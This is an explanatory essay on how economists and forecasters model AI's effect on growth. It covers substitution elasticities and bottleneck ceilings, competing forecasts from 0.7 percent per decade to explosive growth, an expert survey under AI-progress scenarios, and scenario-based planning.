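A and B both start at 1, so Y is also 1. Machines then improve without limit, which raises A while B stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B). A tenfold rise in A raises total output to 1.82, and even an infinite rise would only raise it to 2. Similarly, a builder with unlimited blueprints can't put up more houses than the bricklayers have time for. If σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(A × B), and a tenfold rise in A raises output to 3.2. Output has no ceiling when σ is 1 or higher.

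The ceiling also depends on how many tasks machines can do. The table shows how high total output could rise, as a multiple of its original level, if machines' productivity at some tasks grew without limit while output from the other tasks stayed the same.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 | 16 | No ceiling |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 10,000 | No ceiling |
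| 99% | 3.2 | 100 | 100 million | No ceiling |
| 100% | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The ceilings rise if displaced workers can move into the remaining tasks. In the two-group example with σ at 0.5, moving everyone into the second group would double B, and output could then quadruple.

The economist Charles Jones gets a result like the one in the table's first row. He calculated that replacing all cognitive labor, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, might raise GDP by only 19 percent, probably over a few decades (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

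### Where the elasticity comes from

Economists think σ is below 1 partly because growth has been so steady. A draft of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* uses a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira to explain why this steadiness is surprising. In the model, income per worker grows at g / (1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is capital's share of income, which rises with automation. If g is 1.33 percent, income grows by 2 percent a year when α is one third and by 4 percent when α is two thirds. Firms have been automating work since the industrial revolution, so under this model both growth and capital's share should have risen. Neither changed much in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

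Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) build on William Baumol's observation that fast-improving industries, such as farming, often shrink as a share of GDP, while slower-improving ones, such as many services, grow. Growth may therefore depend less on what an economy does well than on essential work that is hard to improve. When σ is below 1, automation raises capital's share of income by giving machines more tasks, but better machines lower it by making those tasks cheap. If these effects balance, growth can stay steady through a long period of automation.

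This explains the past well, but it makes the model less independent of the growth record than it looks. If economists choose a low σ partly because past growth was steady, that choice limits how much growth can accelerate in their forecasts.

Direct estimates of σ also rely on past data. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 in their scenarios for 2030, a value that goes back to a 2019 study of three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below 1, where there is a ceiling, to above 1, where there is none.

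It is hard to estimate that ceiling from small changes in the economy. If A rises by 20 percent in the two-group example, total output rises by 9.1 percent when σ is 0.5 and by 9.4 percent when it is 0.8, yet output can at most double in the first case and grow 16-fold in the second. Spending is a better guide, because the automated group's share of spending would fall from 50 to 45 percent in the first case and only to 49 percent in the second. However, other things, such as rising incomes and new products, also change what people buy.

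In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use much more of the historical record. They estimated how fast machines and workers improved at their tasks. They also asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". By their estimates, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the American private sector would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) from 1950 to 2023.

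They then simulated the future with two sets of numbers. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income becomes infinite around 2060. Both simulations use the same model, so nearly all of the difference comes from which part of the past AI is assumed to resemble.

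### If machines can do nearly everything

An elasticity (σ) estimated from past automation may not apply once machines can do nearly all tasks, because firms in the past always had a large amount of human work to combine with their machines. Over time, firms might redesign production to need less of whatever remains scarce, as when factory-made wall panels reduce the need for bricklayers. The long-run σ could then be higher than the estimates. But σ could be lower if nothing can replace the last human tasks. The Lucas critique applies too, because the estimated σ summarizes choices that firms made under past conditions.

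As automation nears completion, σ also matters less than the share of tasks that still need people. With σ at 0.5, going from 90 to 99 percent automation raises the ceiling on output from 10 to 100 times its original level, and full automation removes the ceiling at any σ. Past data can't show how small the share of tasks needing people will become. That depends partly on engineering and partly on whether people will still want human nurses, judges or musicians.

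The work on bottlenecks is also less varied than one might expect from the number of papers. Charles Jones is an author of all four studies described so far, including the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues.

### From 0.7 percent in a decade to 30 percent a year

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast avoids much of this by covering only ten years. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu estimated that AI could replace or help with nearly 20 percent of the tasks in the US labor market, but that using it would be profitable for only about a quarter of those, or 5 percent of all tasks. Total factor productivity would rise by about 0.7 percent over the decade, which implies that AI would cut the cost of those tasks by roughly 14 percent on average (5 percent × 14 percent = 0.7 percent). GDP would rise by about 1.1 percent in total, or 1.8 percent at most.

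This method is reasonable for judging the tools that were available when Acemoglu wrote. The savings come from studies of AI in real workplaces, so the forecast describes what would happen if similar tools spread. The method is much less useful for judging AI that can do tasks those tools couldn't. The inputs are uncertain even for the same kind of AI. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure.

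At the other extreme, Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, put the probability of explosive growth before 2100 at 10 percent or more, as Coefficient Giving records, and gave at least 25 percent to a slowdown. To get the 10 percent, Davidson multiplied a chance of over 30 percent that human-level AI arrives in time by a chance of over one third that it then leads to explosive growth.

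Davidson's 30 percent now looks far too low. By 2024, forecasters on Metaculus were giving human-level AI a better than 95 percent chance of arriving before 2040. If we use 95 percent instead and keep the one third, the chance of explosive growth rises to about 32 percent. This is only a rough update, because the Metaculus question may have an easier definition of human-level AI, but it does show that most of the remaining uncertainty is about economics.

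In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find that standard growth models usually predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. This holds under several assumptions about returns to scale and delays in investment. Among the obstacles they consider, regulation could be enough to prevent growth from rising tenfold. A 2024 version of the paper gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor, according to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

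A simplified calculation shows why full automation could have this effect. If machines can do everything, including building more machines, the economy no longer has to wait for more workers. It grows each year by

growth = s / k − d

where s is the share of output that people invest, k is the value of the machines needed to produce one dollar of output a year, and d is the share of the machines that wears out each year. Korinek and colleagues put k at 3.5 and d at 5 percent for today's economy. If people invest a quarter of output, growth is only 2 percent. To reach 30 percent, k would have to fall to about 0.7, so that machines produced their own cost in less than nine months.

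Full automation is therefore not enough unless the machines are also cheap compared with what they produce. That is plausible, because a computer that does an engineer's job could cost far less than a year of the engineer's salary. But robots, power stations and factories cost more, and their future prices depend on engineering and can't be predicted from growth data.

*AI and explosive growth redux*, a later work by the research organization Epoch AI, suggests that the acceleration might start before automation is complete. In its default simulation, growth exceeds 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

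Such growth might not last. In the simple task model with σ at 0.5, automating 30 percent of tasks could roughly double output if workers moved freely into the remaining tasks. At 20 percent growth, the economy would reach that ceiling in about four years and would then have to automate more tasks to keep growing. A model that shows a high growth rate in one year can therefore seem to contradict one that shows a limited rise in output, even if both use the same assumptions about how tasks combine to produce output.

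GDP could also understate or overstate growth. Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that we can infer very little from theory alone about how full automation would affect measured GDP growth.

### A case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. They argue this even though they write that the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, citing OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem as an example.

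They accept that a textbook growth model can easily produce explosive growth, but they think several assumptions would all have to hold for it to happen in practice. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce instead of on things that still need human labor or scarce materials. Firms would need customers and a reason to invest. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little economic damage. AI would also have to automate research so that technology itself improved explosively.

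Moll and Imas advise people to think about how rich they expect to be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. An economy grows by 4.7 percent a year if it doubles in 15 years, and by 16.6 percent if it grows tenfold. They expect most people would choose lower growth rates if they did this.

That is useful arithmetic, but our sense of what is plausible comes from living with slow growth. At 8 percent a year, the rate South Korea sustained for about three decades, an economy becomes ten times as large in 30 years. Few Koreans in 1960 would have thought that likely. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu also cites many cases of double-digit growth in countries catching up with richer ones. But those countries could copy existing technology, while the richest economies would have to invent theirs.

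A stronger reply is that double-digit growth doesn't require all of these assumptions to hold completely. With σ at 0.5, if machines became vastly more productive at 60 percent of tasks and workers moved into the other 40 percent, output could rise to 6.25 times its old level. Spread over 15 years, that is 13 percent growth a year, even though people still do those remaining tasks and consumers spend most of their money on them. This calculation also doesn't depend on an explosion in research.

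But it does need almost perfect mobility and very fast adoption, and the evidence on both points favors Moll and Imas. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of work, and that people were using it for only a tenth of that. Reaching the example's 60 percent within 15 years would require firms to reorganize much faster than they have so far, and a great many office workers to learn manual or caring jobs.

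AI might speed up its own adoption by helping engineers automate the tasks that slow everything else down. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to this point, because economists treat such bottlenecks as a serious limit on growth. How long each bottleneck lasts matters at least as much as how severe it is. If robots could take over most manual work within five years of AI mastering office work, a low σ would delay rapid growth without preventing it. Past technologies spread slowly, but none could help design and install its successors as much as AI might.

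Moll and Andrew Ho have bet $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen that US real GDP per person will not rise 15 percent above its earlier peak within a year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). The bet breaks even if the chance of such a rise is 20 percent. Moll and Ho presumably think the chance is lower than that, and their opponents higher.

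Like a bet on interest rates, this one pays the believers when they may already be richer. With θ at 1, someone who is 15 percent richer values an extra dollar 13 percent less, which raises the break-even probability from 20 to about 22 percent. The correction is small because the bet pays as soon as growth reaches 15 percent, long before money could lose most of its value. (MacAskill's winnings would go to charity.)

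### What experts forecast if AI advances rapidly

Karger and colleagues tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organizations, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the economists and AI specialists $100 an hour.

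All participants forecast US economic growth, first without conditions and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI can do all this as cheaply and reliably as people do, though firms might not yet use it widely. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent.

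The table shows the median forecasts of annual GDP growth, averaged over the five years leading up to each date.

| Group | 2030, no condition | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, no condition | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

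Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist would expect growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050. That is below the baseline that Moll and Imas suggest, even though they argue against explosive growth. But the economists' median range for 2050 under rapid progress was wide, from 1 to 7 percent, with a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent.

Assuming the same pace of AI progress did not narrow the range of economists' forecasts. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2030. The middle 80 percent ran from 0.73 to 4.56 percent with no assumed pace of progress, and from 1.21 to 6.42 percent under rapid progress, which is over a third wider. These ranges combine disagreement between economists with each economist's own uncertainty. To isolate the disagreement, Karger and colleagues split the variation in long-run forecasts by source. Beliefs about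 the effects of AI progress accounted for more of the variation than beliefs about the progress itself. Forecasts also differed more within groups than between them.

This is evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Cunningham's collection *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over all work within 20 years and growth reaches about 18 percent a year. The economists in the survey evidently expect highly capable AI to have very different effects.

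The survey doesn't fully settle the question, though. Its scenarios stop in 2030, so two people who accept the rapid scenario can still disagree about how capable AI will be in 2045. Some of the disagreement about 2050 that Karger and colleagues attribute to economics may therefore be about later AI progress. The pooled distributions also cap growth at 10 percent to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. Some of the AI specialists forecast growth well above this cap, so the pooled results can't show how much people disagree about explosive growth.

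The sample is another limitation. About 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, and the final group included just two of the well-known economists the researchers tried to recruit. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, which made little difference, but they couldn't adjust for what people who ignored the invitation believed about AI.

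### Have experts been right about changes of this size?

The economists justified their forecasts partly by citing past growth rates and how slowly earlier technologies had spread. These are good reasons to expect ordinary growth in most decades, but they aren't independent evidence on whether AI will be an exception. Averaging many such forecasts reduces the effect of individual mistakes but doesn't correct any assumption the forecasters share.

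Superforecasters have the best record of any group in the survey, but they earned it mainly in geopolitical tournaments, where they answered many questions and soon learned whether they were right. Nobody has had such practice with a tenfold rise in growth, because the last comparable change was the industrial revolution. Skill at judging evidence probably carries over to some extent, but forecasters can't work out from skill alone how often economies change this way. AI specialists have more direct knowledge of the technology, but predicting what a model will be able to do is different from predicting how hospitals, builders and governments will use it.

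By 2030 it will be clear which scenario best described AI progress and whether growth was closer to 2.5 or 3.7 percent. The advances in mathematics that impressed Moll and Imas came after the survey closed and resemble the research part of the rapid scenario. They are a reason to raise that scenario's probability above 14 percent, though they are not evidence about household robots. If the 2030 forecasts prove accurate, that will be only modest evidence for the 2050 forecasts, because most experts expect nothing extraordinary by 2030 even under rapid progress.

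People may keep disagreeing even as this evidence arrives. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups stay far apart, even when they have an incentive to find common ground, because they begin with different assumptions. For example, one can start from the steady growth of modern times or from the long acceleration before it, and the same new AI model can seem to confirm either choice.

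### Planning without probabilities

People who can't agree on probabilities can still work out what would follow from different assumptions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, developed a method for this called robust decision making. Without first deciding which future is most likely, analysts simulate a plan under many possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and look for changes that would make it work acceptably in most of those futures.

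The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues serve a similar purpose, but have no probabilities attached, unlike those by Wachter and Wachter, who used coin flips. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the gain in total factor productivity is approximately labor's 60 percent share of income multiplied by the share of work that AI can affect, the share of that work where people use it, and the gain on each task (in logarithms).

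| Scenario for 2030 | Work AI can affect | Share of that work done with AI | Gain per task | Gain in total factor productivity | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 35% | 0.7% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 57% | 3% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 123% | 15% | +32% |

The modest scenario already reaches Acemoglu's ten-year gain by 2030. A reader who disagrees with a scenario can see which number to change. For example, someone who expects firms to adopt AI slowly can lower the third column and keep the rest.

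Actual outcomes could fall outside these scenarios. The extreme one leaves out rapid progress in robotics and much of the feedback from AI research to further automation, so growth could exceed its 15 percent a year. All three leave out catastrophes and financial crises. They also use the same σ of 0.5, so a plan that works in all of them could still fail if that value is wrong.

Scenarios can still reveal problems that a single forecast would miss. In the extreme scenario, labor's share of income falls so far that total labor income is about 1 percent lower than without AI (0.45 × 1.32 = 0.594, compared with 0.60), while income from capital is about 80 percent higher. A government that relied on payroll taxes would collect almost no extra revenue from the boom, at a time when many displaced workers needed support. It could prepare by passing a law now that shifts taxes from wages to capital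 only if labor's share falls below a set level, which might never happen in the modest scenario.
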